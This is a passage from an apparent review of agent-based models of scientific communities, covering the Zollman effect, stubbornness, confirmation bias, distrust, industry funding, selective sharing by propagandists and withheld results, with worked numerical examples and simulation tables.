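Sharing genuine evidence can also do harm when people choose whom to talk to. Stein, Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *Free information disrupts even Bayesian crowds*, simulated 100 agents who each start with one piece of evidence and never gather any more. The agents meet in pairs, and one passes on her best evidence for and against a claim, in proportion to her credence. If she is 90% sure of the claim and can pass on ten pieces, she tries to send nine for it and one against.

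The simulation varies how many pieces of information an agent can pass on at once and how strongly agents prefer partners who agree with them. At the strongest preference tested, an agent with a credence of 0.4 is about 1,000 times as likely to choose a given partner who shares that credence as a given partner whose credence is 0.9.

Agents who could exchange a lot of evidence came closest to the truth when they mixed freely, but split into two opposed camps when they strongly preferred like-minded partners. In the second case, agents whose first piece of evidence was misleading mostly met one another, and large exchanges made them confident before they had heard much from the other side. Smaller exchanges gave moderate results in both cases.

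This harm seems to occur only when sorting is quite strong. In Stein and colleagues' regression for the whole population, larger exchanges helped on average, and the estimated benefit disappeared only when the preference for like-minded partners was about 1.4 standard deviations above its mean. Even in the worst conditions, agents usually ended somewhat closer to the truth than they began.

The Zollman effect can't occur here either, because nobody chooses what to investigate. The evidence that would correct the misled agents already exists but doesn't reach them, so the obvious remedy is more contact between the camps. Zollman's complete network, by contrast, fails even though everyone is already in contact.

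Hallgren and colleagues also tested how a change of theory spreads. In another simulation of the phlogiston and oxygen theories, the evidence changed partway through to favour oxygen, but only four of the 24 agents could see this clearly. The other twenty switched to oxygen much sooner when agents shared their support for each theory. When agents shared only the theories' predictions, the twenty predicted slightly better but switched more slowly than with no communication.

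Unlike the listeners in Assaad's testimony group, these agents average their neighbours' support with their own rather than counting it as new evidence, so repeating an opinion doesn't strengthen it. The change of theory also spread faster in a complete network than in two communities joined by a few ties, and in a cycle it was still under way when the simulation ended. Because these agents don't choose their experiments, the comparison shows how quickly a correction spreads, not the risk that a community stops looking for one.

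In *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026), each agent's theory is a small neural network, and agents tend to collect data where their theory has already worked well. They can also copy parts of their colleagues' theories. In 2,301 simulations, Louis and Dubova varied how strongly agents preferred to copy whoever seemed most successful.

A stronger preference correlated with better results for the worst quarter of theories (0.36) and worse results for the best quarter (−0.57), while the average hardly changed. Agents quickly dropped poor theories, but they also became more alike and explored fewer alternatives. They could judge a theory's success only on the data they had, and as the problems became more complex, that success became a less reliable guide to how well the theory really worked.

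This result supports Zollman's claim that communities can lose useful diversity too soon. But it doesn't show that fewer ties would preserve that diversity, because Louis and Dubova changed whom agents preferred to copy, not how many colleagues they could see. Their agents also build new theories, while Zollman's choose between two existing ones.

### Possibility, potential and forecast

Like the parameter tests, these structural tests matter more for some uses of Zollman's model than for others. No later model can refute the claim that more communication can make a community less reliable. Philosophers call an account of how something could happen a how-possibly explanation. Conor Mayo-Wilson and Zollman have argued that modellers who want only such an explanation need not check their model against data.

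Frey and Šešelja think that showing something is merely possible has little value. The drinking model also describes a possible world, but we learn nothing from it about alcohol in ours. They argue that a model is informative only if we can use it to draw correct conclusions about what would happen if particular conditions changed.

A more ambitious aim is to find a mechanism that is likely enough in real communities to be worth looking for, which one might call a how-potentially explanation. For this purpose the failures to reproduce the effect are useful, because they narrow the search. Šešelja uses them to list the conditions under which too much communication could cause a community to drop the better theory:

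- The problem is hard.
- Nothing else, such as caution about switching, keeps people working on different theories.
- Work on one theory gives no insight into its rivals.

She adds that there may be further conditions nobody has found yet. Even so, a historian or sociologist could check a real field against these three, and a field that fails any of them is a poor place to look for the Zollman effect.

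To forecast the effect in a particular field, modellers would have to use data from that field, perhaps citation records, to set the number of researchers, the size of their studies and the pattern of their contacts. They would also have to show that the model reproduces what is already known about the field. Urban planners have built simulations this way to guide transport investment. Zollman chose his settings to illustrate a mechanism, so his 8-point gap is not an estimate of what a real group of ten researchers would gain by sharing less.

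## Stubbornness, exploration and distrust as substitutes for sparse networks

A sparse network protects a better theory by keeping discouraging results from some researchers. Researchers who see those results can also protect the theory if they are slow to act on them. They may hold firm beliefs, regularly try the method that seems less promising, or discount their colleagues' reports. Modellers have tested all three behaviours, mostly in versions of Zollman's 2010 model, where nobody knows either method's success rate.

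### Firm starting beliefs

In that model, new results move a researcher's estimate of a method's success rate less when the sum α + β, called *M*, is larger. In the earlier example, 8 successes in 12 trials moved one researcher from 0.5 to 0.63 and another, with firmer beliefs, only to 0.52. A researcher with an *M* of 7,000 needs 7,000 new trials to move halfway from her old estimate to the observed rate.

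Zollman simulated a cycle, a wheel and a complete network of seven researchers, and raised the cap on α and β from 4 to 7,000. With a cap of 1,000, the cycle was still the most reliable. Near 3,000, the three networks did almost equally well, though slightly worse than the best network at either extreme. At the highest caps, the order reversed, and the complete network was by far the best.

The earlier example of seven researchers who share everything shows why firm beliefs help the complete network. The three who used the better method had 1,470 successes in 3,000 trials, and the four who used the worse one had 1,996 in 4,000. Suppose one of the three initially estimated the success rates at 0.60 for the better method and 0.45 for the worse. If *M* is 4 for both, her estimates become 0.490 and 0.499, so she switches to the worse method. If *M* is 7,000, they become 0.567 and 0.468, so she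 keeps using the better one. Even once she knows that the worse method succeeds 49.9% of the time, she has only about a 1 in 300 chance of ever giving up the better one because of bad luck.

Firm beliefs protect mistakes just as well. Suppose a researcher knows that the worse method succeeds 49.9% of the time, but starts with an estimate of 0.30 for the better one and an *M* of 7,000. She needs about 1.4 million trials of the better method before her estimate passes 0.499. If she is in a cycle and only one of her neighbours uses it, that takes about 1,400 rounds. Her other neighbour begins to learn about the method only when she starts using it herself. Three such sceptics in a row would need more than 4,000 rounds, and with worse starting beliefs they could need more than 10,000. In a complete network, all three would learn from the same trials and change their minds after about 1,400 rounds.

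This matters because Zollman counted groups that still disagreed after 10,000 rounds as failures, and the cycle's reliability fell mainly because more groups reached that limit without agreeing. Bala and Goyal's equal-payoff result implies that members of a connected network can't use two methods of unequal quality forever. These disagreements would therefore have ended eventually, some of them with everyone using the better method, so a later cut-off would make the cycle look more reliable.

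Zollman defended the cut-off on the grounds that 10,000 rounds is already extreme. A group of seven would run 70 million trials in that time, and few sciences could wait that long. His simulations show that firm beliefs and missing links between researchers both slow a community down, and that a community with both may take too long to be useful. They don't show that stubborn researchers in a sparse network disagree permanently.

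### Trying the other method on purpose

In *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*, Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016) model researchers who sometimes explore. In each round, with probability 1 − ε, a researcher uses the method with the best average payoff so far, and with probability ε, the other method. The worse method's payoff is always 0. The better method's payoff is drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 9, so it is often negative.

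The cycle did better when ε was 0.05 and the complete network did better when it was 0.35. Suppose all eight researchers in a group have come to prefer the worse method. At least one of them tries the better method in about a third of rounds if ε is 0.05, and in 97% of rounds if ε is 0.35. Everyone in a complete network sees each of these trials, while in a cycle only the researcher and her two neighbours do. Once exploration steadily produces evidence about the neglected method, missing ties mostly keep that evidence from people who need it.

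Researchers with any ε above zero keep trying both methods, so they can't permanently abandon the better one. Researchers in either network would eventually find it, but how much they lose before then depends on the network.

Rosenstock and colleagues reran this model with means from 1 to 4 and standard deviations of 3 and 9, using 1,000 rounds, batches of 50 trials and 100 runs per setting. The gap between the networks shrank when they raised the mean or lowered the standard deviation, whether researchers explored a little or a lot. Both changes make misleading batches rarer, as a calculation like the earlier one for drug trials shows. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 9, about 22% of batches make the better method look worse. Lowering the standard deviation to 3 reduces this to about 1%, and raising the mean to 4 instead reduces it to less than 0.1%. So the complete network's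 advantage among researchers who explore a lot depends on the problem being hard, as the Zollman effect does.

Exploring at a fixed rate also keeps lowering researchers' payoffs after they have learned which method is better. If the better method yields 1 on average and the other yields 0, researchers who try the worse method 35% of the time average 0.65 per trial, while those who try it 5% of the time average 0.95. The complete network's advantage at the higher rate is over a cycle that explores just as much, so it doesn't show that a community should explore that much. A community could avoid most of this loss by exploring less as its evidence grows.

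Kummerfeld and Zollman worried mainly that scientists left to themselves would explore too little. They call this condition the "scientific state of nature" and argue that it is inefficient. If the earlier clinician with a credence of 0.45 in a new drug runs a trial, she expects 0.01 fewer cures now and about 0.005 more for each later patient. With only one more patient to treat, she has no reason to run it. But if eight clinicians in her position each have one more patient and would all see her result, the trial adds about 0.04 cures across those eight patients.

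### Ignoring surprising results

Confirmation bias is the tendency to accept evidence that fits one's beliefs and to resist evidence that does not. Gabriel and O’Connor (2026), in *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*, added it to Zollman's 2010 model. Everyone sees everyone's results, and each researcher always counts her own. When a colleague reports a batch, she works out the probability λ that she would have given to exactly that number of successes. She then accepts the batch with probability

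λ^*t*

and otherwise ignores it. The number *t* measures the strength of the bias. If *t* is 0, she accepts everything. If λ is 0.1, she accepts the batch 56% of the time when *t* is 0.25, 32% when it is 0.5 and 18% when it is 0.75.

As Gabriel and O'Connor raised *t* from 0 to 0.75, groups settled on the better method more often. Researchers who preferred that method were slow to accept their colleagues' bad results with it, so someone was usually still testing it when better results arrived.

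The bias also makes researchers ignore much of the evidence that agrees with them, because any exact number of successes in a batch of 1,000 trials is improbable. Even a researcher who is certain that a method succeeds half the time assigns a probability of only about 2.5% to the most likely result, 500 successes. When *t* is 0.5, she accepts that result 16% of the time. In a group of ten, she would accept at most about 1.4 of her nine colleagues' batches per round on average, fewer than the two she would see in a cycle.

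So this form of confirmation bias works partly by reducing communication, much as a sparse network does. It also favours results that agree with what the researcher already believes. For example, if her own first batch had 520 successes and *t* is 0.5, she accepts a colleague's batch of 520 about 13% of the time and a batch of 480 about 6% of the time.

Favouring agreeable results seems to help by itself. In their original study, Gabriel and O'Connor also tried a rule under which a researcher considers only which method a batch of results supports, and is more likely to accept the batch the more confident she is in that method. A confident researcher then accepts nearly all agreeable results, yet groups again did better with more bias. In *Moderate confirmation bias enhances collective decision-making*, Bergerot, Barfuss and Romanczuk also found that the bias can help groups choosing between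 two options, using a model where agents learn by trial and error instead of by Bayes' rule.

Here too, groups take longer to agree. Without bias, all of Gabriel and O'Connor's groups agreed within 10,000 rounds, but when *t* was 0.75, up to 5% still had not agreed after 30,000. They suggest that a group that needs a decent option soon may do better with less bias, even if it misses the best option more often.

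The benefit also depends on researchers having some chance of accepting any result, however surprising. When Gabriel and O'Connor made them reject every result whose probability fell below a fixed threshold, some groups split permanently. Researchers who thought poorly of the better method never tried it themselves, and they found its real success rate too surprising to believe, so nothing could change their minds.

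### Distrust between groups

Researchers may also discount results because of who reports them. In *Diversity, Trust and Conformity*, Fazelpour and Steel divided the researchers in Zollman's 2010 model into two social groups that did not differ in knowledge or skill. They found that moderate distrust between the groups could improve learning by keeping both methods in use for longer.

Suppose the three of the seven researchers who use the better method get 510, 470 and 490 successes in 1,000 trials each, again 1,470 in total. The first belongs to one social group and the other two to another. If she fully trusts the other two's results, her estimate is 0.490, below the 0.499 for the worse method, and she switches. If she counts each of their trials as only a quarter of a trial, her estimate is (510 + 240) ÷ (1,000 + 500), or 0.500, and she continues. The other two give up the better method,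 but she keeps producing evidence that could persuade them to return to it.

Fazelpour and Steel also studied researchers who feel pressure to agree with members of their own social group. When this pressure was mild, mixed groups learned better than uniform ones because the presence of outsiders weakened it. The two results suggest that a mixed group may gain something from a little distrust that already exists, but they are not a reason to encourage distrust.

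Distrust is more dangerous when it grows with disagreement. O'Connor and Weatherall were interested in the long dispute over chronic Lyme disease. Some doctors believe the infection can survive a short course of antibiotics and that patients with lasting symptoms need months of treatment. Most doctors disagree, citing randomised trials in which long treatment did not help. Both sides want to help the same patients and can read the same studies, but each discounts the other's evidence.

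O'Connor and Weatherall modelled this with Zollman's 2007 bandit problem and complete networks of up to 20 researchers. Let *d* be the difference between the credences of the researcher who reports a result and the one who hears it, and let *m* measure how quickly distrust grows with that difference. They used Jeffrey's rule, a version of Bayes' rule for evidence that may not be genuine. Their formulas simplify to

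new credence = old credence + (1 − *md*) × (credence by Bayes' rule − old credence)

If *md* is 1 or more, the researcher ignores the result.

Suppose a new treatment cures either 60% or 40% of patients and *m* is 2. An optimist with a credence of 0.6 tries the treatment on ten patients and cures seven, which raises his credence to 0.88. A sceptic with a credence of 0.2 hears about it. If she trusted him fully, her credence would rise to 0.56 and she would start using the treatment too. But the initial difference between their credences, *d*, is 0.4, so *md* is 0.8 and she moves only a fifth of the way, to 0.27. His success has therefore widened the difference to 0.61, which makes *md* more than 1, so she will ignore his next result. If he keeps succeeding and nobody has a credence between theirs, she will never learn that he is right.

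When *m* is 1 or less, researchers never ignore each other completely, and the community always agrees in the end. In the cases O'Connor and Weatherall report, raising *m* from 0 to 1 made agreement take two to three times as long on average. When *m* is above 1, a community can become permanently polarized, with some members almost certain of the truth and others ignoring their evidence. Over all the settings they tried, 40% of runs ended in a correct consensus, 10% in a wrong one and 50% in polarization. These shares depend heavily on the chosen settings, and a run counted as polarized even if only one researcher held out. But stronger distrust did more than delay a correct consensus, since it also left more researchers with false beliefs on average.

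In a version of the model in which researchers treated a distrusted colleague's report as evidence for the opposite conclusion, even more of them tended to end up with false beliefs. But all the researchers in these models report honestly, so the results don't count against distrusting someone who skews her data.

In both this model and Gabriel and O'Connor's, disagreement becomes permanent only if some researchers stop influencing others altogether. The difference between very weak influence and none may matter less in practice. When O'Connor and Weatherall let influence shrink towards zero without reaching it, communities took so long to agree that they were effectively polarized. A scientist watching such a community for twenty years could not tell whether its disagreement was temporary.

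### When bad reasoning helps the group

In *Wisdom of Crowds vs. Groupthink*, Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2010) compared people who face bandit problems in groups and in isolation. In 2011 they gave the name "independence thesis" to the claim that rational individuals can form irrational groups and irrational individuals can form rational ones. According to O'Connor and Weatherall, the three proved that some rules for exploring are ideal for an individual but not for a group, and that the reverse is true of others.

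Some of the mechanisms in this section don't involve bad reasoning. A stubborn researcher with firm starting beliefs still updates them by Bayes' rule, and her only fault may be that she began more confident than she had reason to be. A researcher who explores may reason better than her myopic colleagues. Confirmation bias, which makes a researcher throw away good data, is the clearest case of an individual fault that helps the group.

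Confirmation bias can help in these models even though it makes researchers throw away data. This is surprising because the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a person who wants the best expected payoff never does worse on average by using free evidence before she decides. But a myopic researcher doesn't take into account that her decision also determines what evidence she and her colleagues will see next. Confirmation bias makes up for this by keeping her testing a method that a more far-sighted researcher might keep testing anyway, to learn from the results.

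This suggests an objection to relying on biased researchers. A community could get the same benefit by agreeing to explore. Suppose ten researchers share all their results and interpret them correctly, but agree that one of them will always test whichever treatment is out of favour. The group can then never permanently abandon the better treatment. With Zollman's cure rates of 50% and 50.1%, the group loses at most about one cure per round, since only one batch of 1,000 patients gets the less favoured treatment. Like the remedies that Rosenstock and colleagues prefer to sparse networks, this arrangement lets everyone use all the data.

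The objection is strong where somebody can arrange such an agreement and enforce it. The researcher who tests the unpopular treatment makes a sacrifice that benefits all ten, so she may need a reward, perhaps from a funding body. Outside organised science, there may be nobody to assign the work or pay for it. People who are slightly too attached to their own views would then provide some exploration that the group could not otherwise arrange.

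In medicine, exploration can also conflict with research ethics. A widely accepted principle called equipoise allows doctors to enrol patients in a trial only if there is real uncertainty about which treatment is better. A doctor who has become convinced that a treatment is worse can't simply agree to keep giving it to patients for her colleagues' benefit. If doctors honestly disagree, each can prescribe the treatment she believes in, and the community will still test both.

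## Biased funders and groups that withhold results

The researchers in the models so far report their results honestly, even when they are stubborn or distrust each other. Real research often attracts people with a stake in the answer. They can produce skewed data, choose which scientists to fund, publicise only the findings that suit them, or keep their own results secret. Sparse networks protect a community against bad luck, but they do little against these practices and sometimes make the damage worse.

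### A source that never changes position

In *The problem of intransigently biased agents* (2015), Holman and Bruner added one intransigently biased agent to Zollman's community of truth seekers. This agent never changes position and, unlike a stubborn but honest researcher, produces skewed results. They concluded that such an agent prevents the community from ever converging to the truth.

An example based on Zollman's 2010 model shows how this can happen. Suppose the better method succeeds 50% of the time and the worse one 40%. A company scientist always uses the worse method and reports a success rate of 65%, perhaps because he picks easy patients. Nine honest researchers see all his results and each other's. Once they settle on the better method, only he still tests the worse one, so their estimate of it climbs towards 65%. When it passes 50%, they switch, and their own trials soon bring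 the estimate back down. One round of their trials adds nine results averaging 10 points below 50%, which offset six rounds of his results at 15 points above. In the long run, the nine therefore use the worse method in about one round out of six.

In a cycle of ten researchers, only the biased researcher's two neighbours see his results, but each has to check them almost alone. Each one's other neighbour sees only honest results for the worse method, drops it, and so produces no more data on it. Even if a neighbour of the biased researcher uses the worse method in every round, she sees one batch of his results at 65% for each batch of her own at 40%. The average is 52.5%, which is high enough that she never returns to the better method.

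Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, report that scientists in Holman and Bruner's model did best when they were highly connected to each other. They take this as a limit on Zollman's suggestion that less connected communities are more successful. But dense ties are not a complete defence, because the cycle protects the seven researchers who have no tie to the company scientist. If he reported 75% instead of 65%, honest researchers would waste 2.5 batches per round on the worse method in the complete network, compared with 2 in the cycle.

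A better defence is for researchers to stop trusting a biased colleague. In one of the two solutions Holman and Bruner explored, researchers choose whom to trust as they go along, which changes the network. Researchers can judge a colleague by whether his results are plausible, and this is easier when he reports large batches of trials. If a method really succeeds 40% of the time, an honest researcher will get at least 7 successes in 10 trials about one time in 18, but at least 65 in 100 less than one time in a million. Weatherall and colleagues report that, for this reason, researchers who could ignore improbable results did better with large batches.

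Such rules can also shut out honest colleagues and split a community permanently, as in the earlier models of confirmation bias and distrust.

### Choosing whom to fund

A company can also bias a field in which every scientist is honest. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner 2017) illustrates this with drugs that doctors hoped would prevent heart attacks by suppressing irregular heartbeats.

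In the late 1970s, cardiologists disagreed about how to test drugs for irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard thought the drugs might be dangerous and measured deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded the quicker method. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth held the same views before and after he worked with industry. Company-funded researchers published a lot and gained influence, and their measure became standard. A large randomised trial, reported in 1989, showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, possibly hundreds of thousands.

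In Holman and Bruner's model, 20 researchers compare a drug with no treatment. The drug succeeds 45% of the time and no treatment 50%. Each researcher has her own way of measuring success, which may make the drug look better or worse than it is. Occasionally a newcomer replaces one of them and adopts an existing researcher's method. Researchers differ in how many trials they run, and those who run more are more likely to pass on their methods. A company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method makes the drug look better than it is by more than a set margin.

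Suppose each of the 20 researchers runs 75 trials per round and four of them use a flattering method. A newcomer has a 20% chance of adopting a flattering method. If the company pays for 100 extra trials by each of the four, they run 700 of the community's 1,900 trials and the chance rises to 37%. A newcomer who adopts a flattering method also qualifies for company money, so the company now funds five researchers and the next newcomer is even more likely to adopt a flattering method.

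In the simulations, more company funding made the community less likely to settle on the better option. If all researchers measured success in the same way, the company had nobody to favour, so its funding did not have this effect. Transient diversity helps in Zollman's models because everyone agrees on what counts as a success. Differences in how researchers measured success allowed the company to favour some of them over others, and made the community less reliable even without company funding.

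Public funding can make this worse. Holman and Bruner added a public agency that supported anyone who ran more than 75 trials per round. A researcher with 60 trials of her own and 20 funded by the company would qualify, so she would receive extra money from both the company and the agency for having a method the company likes. This policy lowered the community's reliability. When the agency ignored company-funded trials in choosing whom to support, its money improved reliability significantly. They expect that such a rule might meet opposition.

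Their results generally held in both dense and sparse networks, so changing the number of connections between scientists is not a promising remedy. Scientists who see everyone's data still gain little if most of those data measure the wrong thing.

Companies can select topics as well as methods. Weatherall and colleagues describe how the tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose sound research linked asbestos to lung cancer. His findings were true, but they helped the industry draw attention away from smoking.

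Recent work applies these ideas to technology companies. Bak-Coleman and O'Connor (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, cite histories of tobacco, asbestos and sugar research. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) examines how far firms invest selectively in particular researchers, and reports that research associated with industry is biased in its choice of topics. This is empirical evidence that firms may be selecting researchers, though the bias could also arise because scientists with certain interests seek out industry partners.

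### Genuine results, selectively shared

In 1954 a committee set up by American tobacco companies sent a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. In it, the committee emphasised research that suited the industry and questioned the rest. Weatherall and colleagues use the term "selective sharing" for passing on genuine results from independent researchers that suit the propagandist and withholding others.

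"How to Beat Science and Influence People" adds policymakers and a propagandist to Zollman's 2007 model. The policymakers run no trials and begin with credences below 0.5 in the better theory. Each sees results from some of the scientists. The propagandist sees every scientist's results and sends all the policymakers the ones that favour the worse theory, but has no influence on the scientists.

Studies can mislead a policymaker even when nobody has falsified anything. In a small example, ten scientists each give ten patients a new treatment that cures 60% of patients on average. The policymaker knows only that the rate is either 60% or 40%, and she starts with a credence of 0.25 that it is 60%. The scientists cure 8, 7, 7, 7, 6, 6, 6, 5, 4 and 4 patients, or 60 out of 100. If she saw all ten studies, the 20 more cures than failures would multiply her odds by 1.5^20, or about 3,300, and raise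 her credence to 0.999. Instead, she listens to one scientist, who cured six patients, and the propagandist sends her the two studies with four cures each. She has now seen 14 cures and 16 failures, and her credence falls to 0.13.

Whether this works over many rounds depends on what share of the scientists she listens to. With these numbers, each scientist she listens to shows her an average of two more cures than failures per round. Each scientist in the community, whether she listens to them or not, also supplies the propagandist with misleading batches that contain an average of about 0.47 more failures than cures per round. Her beliefs therefore move towards the truth, on average, only if she listens to more than about 24% of the scientists, so listening to three is enough in a community of ten but not in one of 20.

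The simulations showed the same pattern. Policymakers did better when they listened to more scientists. If they listened to a fixed number, a larger scientific community did not help them and often made their beliefs less accurate, because it gave the propagandist more misleading results to share. In many settings, all the scientists came to believe the truth while the policymakers became almost certain of the falsehood.

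Batch size matters even more. If each scientist treats 50 patients instead of ten, misleading batches are rare and the policymaker needs to hear from only about 2% of the scientists. If each study has a single patient, even reading every study is not enough. For example, 100 such studies might show 60 cures and 40 failures. If the propagandist sends her the 40 failures again and she counts them twice, she has 60 cures against 80 failures.

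Policymakers in the main version of the model count repeated results twice. When Weatherall and colleagues prevented this, the propagandist had less influence, especially over policymakers who listened to many scientists, but the model's outcomes were otherwise similar.

When a propagandist shares results selectively, a sparse network can help scientists find the truth but leave policymakers with less accurate beliefs. Scientists in a cycle take longer to agree than those in a complete network, which gives the propagandist more time to influence policymakers. When the better option succeeded 55% of the time and batches had five trials, policymakers ended up with more accurate beliefs if the scientists formed a complete network. When it succeeded 70% of the time and batches had 20 trials, the scientists' influence outweighed the propagandist's, and policymakers' beliefs were more accurate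 with the cycle.

This comparison stops when the scientists agree, but a real propagandist might continue after that. If he does, policymakers who are becoming more confident in the wrong view will continue to do so, whichever network the scientists use. Early agreement helps the public mainly if it leads to a decision, such as a new regulation, before he has done much damage.

Companies can also run their own studies and publish only the favourable ones. In the model, a company that does this should make its studies as small as possible. With 1,000 patients, it could run 1,000 one-patient studies and publish only those in which the treatment failed. But Weatherall and colleagues found that selective sharing was often more effective than running such studies, especially when the scientific community was large and the problem hard. Selective sharing is also cheaper, since other people pay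 for the research.

Well-meaning journalists can have a similar but milder effect. Weatherall and colleagues simulated a journalist who reported one result for each side in every round. Policymakers still moved towards the truth, because results for the better theory were stronger on average, but often much more slowly than when the journalist reported two results at random.

The policymakers in these simulations don't consider why the propagandist chose the studies he sent. Suppose the policymaker in the example knows that there were ten studies and that the propagandist passes on every misleading result. If the treatment cured only 40% of patients, he should have had about six misleading studies to send, but he sent two. Two out of ten is about 49 times as likely if the treatment is the better one, so his message should raise her credence from 0.25 to about 0.94. Weatherall and colleagues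 suggest that policymakers might adjust for filtered evidence in a similar way. To make this adjustment, she needs to know how many studies he could have chosen from, which she could learn from a public list of all trials.

### When results flow only one way

Many companies read academic research and publish little of their own. Nautilus' *The Public Cost of Private Science* gives a 2022 estimate that American businesses spent $485 billion on research and development, nearly three quarters of the national total. *Those Who Know Better* (Wu 2023) used Zollman's 2010 model to study what happens when one group sees everyone's results but shares its own only among its members.

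Zollman's example of four medical researchers shows how this can help the group that withholds results. Suppose C works for a company that reads everything and publishes nothing. C sees both bad results with the better treatment and stops testing it, at a credence of 0.32, while D sees only her own bad result and tests the treatment again. If D's successes outnumber her further failures by two, C will return to the treatment. C then benefits from D's persistence, which depended on D not seeing C's result.

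C's results don't help the others, because C withholds them. If C returns to the treatment and D then gives it up after more bad luck, A, B and D will never see C's successes. The company may end up certain of the truth while everyone else uses the worse treatment. In Wu's simulations, if the sharing group was right and the withholding group was wrong, the withholders would eventually learn the truth from the sharers' results.

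Wu simulated groups of 3 to 18 researchers, some of whom withheld their results. The withholders found the better method more often than the sharers. In about 92% of the settings she tried, they also found it more often than a community in which everyone shared. In a different kind of model, where researchers search among many possible solutions, the withholders outperformed a fully sharing community in only a little over half of the settings.

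The same pattern arises when one group ignores another's results. *Epistemic Advantage on the Margin* (Wu 2022) modelled a marginalised group that learns from everyone and a dominant group that learns only from its own members. The marginalised group reached the truth more often than the dominant group and, except on easy problems, more often than a community where everyone listened to everyone. The dominant group did worse than that community, and so did the two groups taken together, which also took longer to reach the truth.

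The earlier estimate for complete networks on hard problems gives a rough idea of the loss. Suppose six of 18 researchers are in the ignored group. The other 12, the dominant group, learn only from each other, so they abandon the better treatment about 1/11 of the time (9%). If all 18 learned from each other, the risk would be about 1/17 (6%). The whole community can agree on the better treatment only if the dominant group finds it, so the chance of agreement on it falls too.

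Seeing more results explains only part of the ignored group's advantage. Wu also simulated networks in which people mostly had ties within their own group. The ignored group still reached the truth more often than the dominant group, even when its members had no more sources than the dominant group's. When the dominant group gave the other group's results less weight instead of ignoring them, both groups always ended up agreeing, but the marginalised group reached the truth sooner.

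Wu warns against treating this as a reason to ignore people. Ignoring them is unjust and harms both the group that does it and the wider community.

Withholding is more tempting, because the group that does it can gain. Consider two groups of nine. By the same estimate, each succeeds about 94% of the time if both share. If both withhold, each learns only from its own nine members and succeeds about 88% of the time. If only one withholds, the sharing group still learns only from its own members and stays at 88%, while the withholding group can do better than 94%. Withholding therefore never lowers a group's chance of success, and can raise it if the other group shares. Wu calls this a weak version of the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory where each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

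This estimate counts only how often each group finds the truth. Companies may also have financial reasons to withhold results, while academic scientists earn credit by publishing.

Wu's results also show that having fewer ties does not always produce the Zollman effect. When one group sees others' results but withholds its own, the network has fewer ties and the community becomes less reliable. Bala and Goyal's equal-payoff result depends on chains of observation running in both directions, and a group that publishes nothing breaks the chain to everyone outside it.

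### Chance errors and planted ones

Having few communication links helps protect a research community against errors that arise by chance. But having more links gives better protection against many deliberately planted errors, because each researcher sees more honest results to weigh against them. The best number of links therefore depends partly on which kind of error is the greater threat.

Whether full sharing is better than a sparser network also depends on the size of the community. With ten researchers and Zollman's very hard problem, full sharing lowers reliability by about 8 percentage points. If nobody has a stake in the answer, that loss may be a good reason to prefer a sparser network. With 100 researchers the loss is less than one point, so even a modest risk that someone will plant skewed data could justify full sharing.

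Unlike the scientists, policymakers in these models run no trials, so their learning of bad results too soon can't cause anyone to abandon a theory. They do best by listening to as many scientists as possible, even if each scientist communicates with few others.

Larger studies reduce both threats because they are less likely to mislead by chance and they give a propagandist less to choose from. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that funders with a fixed budget should pay for a few large studies instead of many small ones. In their simulations, policymakers facing a propagandist had more accurate beliefs when the same total number of trials was divided among fewer scientists.

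However, they left out the runs in which the scientists failed to reach the truth, and small groups fail more often. Their other suggestion, that scientists should combine small studies before publishing them, avoids this higher risk of failure. Ten scientists could still start with different hunches, but a propagandist would see only their combined result.

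## Search problems with many solutions and experiments with people

Most of the communities described so far choose between two methods that everyone knows about. In much research, people instead search among a huge number of possible solutions, most of them untried. Sparse ties have often helped in simulations of this kind of search, which is also the task in most experiments with human groups. But groups fail at these searches for a different reason than in Zollman's model, so the results are only indirect evidence about his model.

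### How copying traps a group

Suppose researchers are developing a paint with three optional additives, A, B and C. There are eight possible recipes, with these qualities:

| Additives | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 10 |

Each researcher adds or removes one additive at random and keeps the change if the paint improves. A researcher who starts with the plain paint is stuck, because any single additive makes it worse, although all three together would double its quality. The plain paint is a local peak, a solution that no single change improves. A problem with many local peaks is called rugged.

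A researcher who starts with additive A has a paint of quality 4, and any of the three changes she can make would improve it. Adding B or C leads on to the best recipe, while removing A leaves her stuck with the plain paint, so she has a two-in-three chance of finding the best recipe. But if she sees that a colleague's plain paint has a quality of 5 and copies it, her chance falls to zero.

Her colleague's report was accurate, whereas researchers in a bandit problem go wrong because chance results mislead them. Larger batches of trials would help those researchers but not her. Also, nobody has abandoned the best recipe, because nobody has made it yet. In both problems, though, people who see each other's work may all end up doing the same thing too soon.

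### Simulations in which sparse ties helped

In 2007 David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated groups whose members copied their most successful neighbour, or changed one component of their own solution if no neighbour was doing better. Smaldino and colleagues report that dense networks did best on simple problems. On complex problems, dense networks were ahead early on, but sparse networks did best in the long run.

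Grim, in *Threshold Phenomena in Epistemic Networks*, used 50 agents whose hypotheses are points on a line. The best hypothesis sits on a narrow peak that is hard to find, and broader peaks lead to worse ones. In each of 100 steps, an agent who can see a better hypothesis than her own has a 50% chance of moving halfway towards it, with a small random error. On two easier landscapes, every network found the best hypothesis in all 100 runs, and the complete network was the fastest. On the hard one, the results were very different:

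| Network of 50 agents | Ties | Runs that found the best hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 50 | 66% |
| Ring with 9% of ties rewired at random | 50 | 55% |
| Random | about 120 | 47% |
| Wheel | about 100 | 42% |
| Ring with two neighbours on each side | 100 | 40% |
| Hub (ties only to one central agent) | 49 | 37% |
| Complete | 1,225 | 32% |

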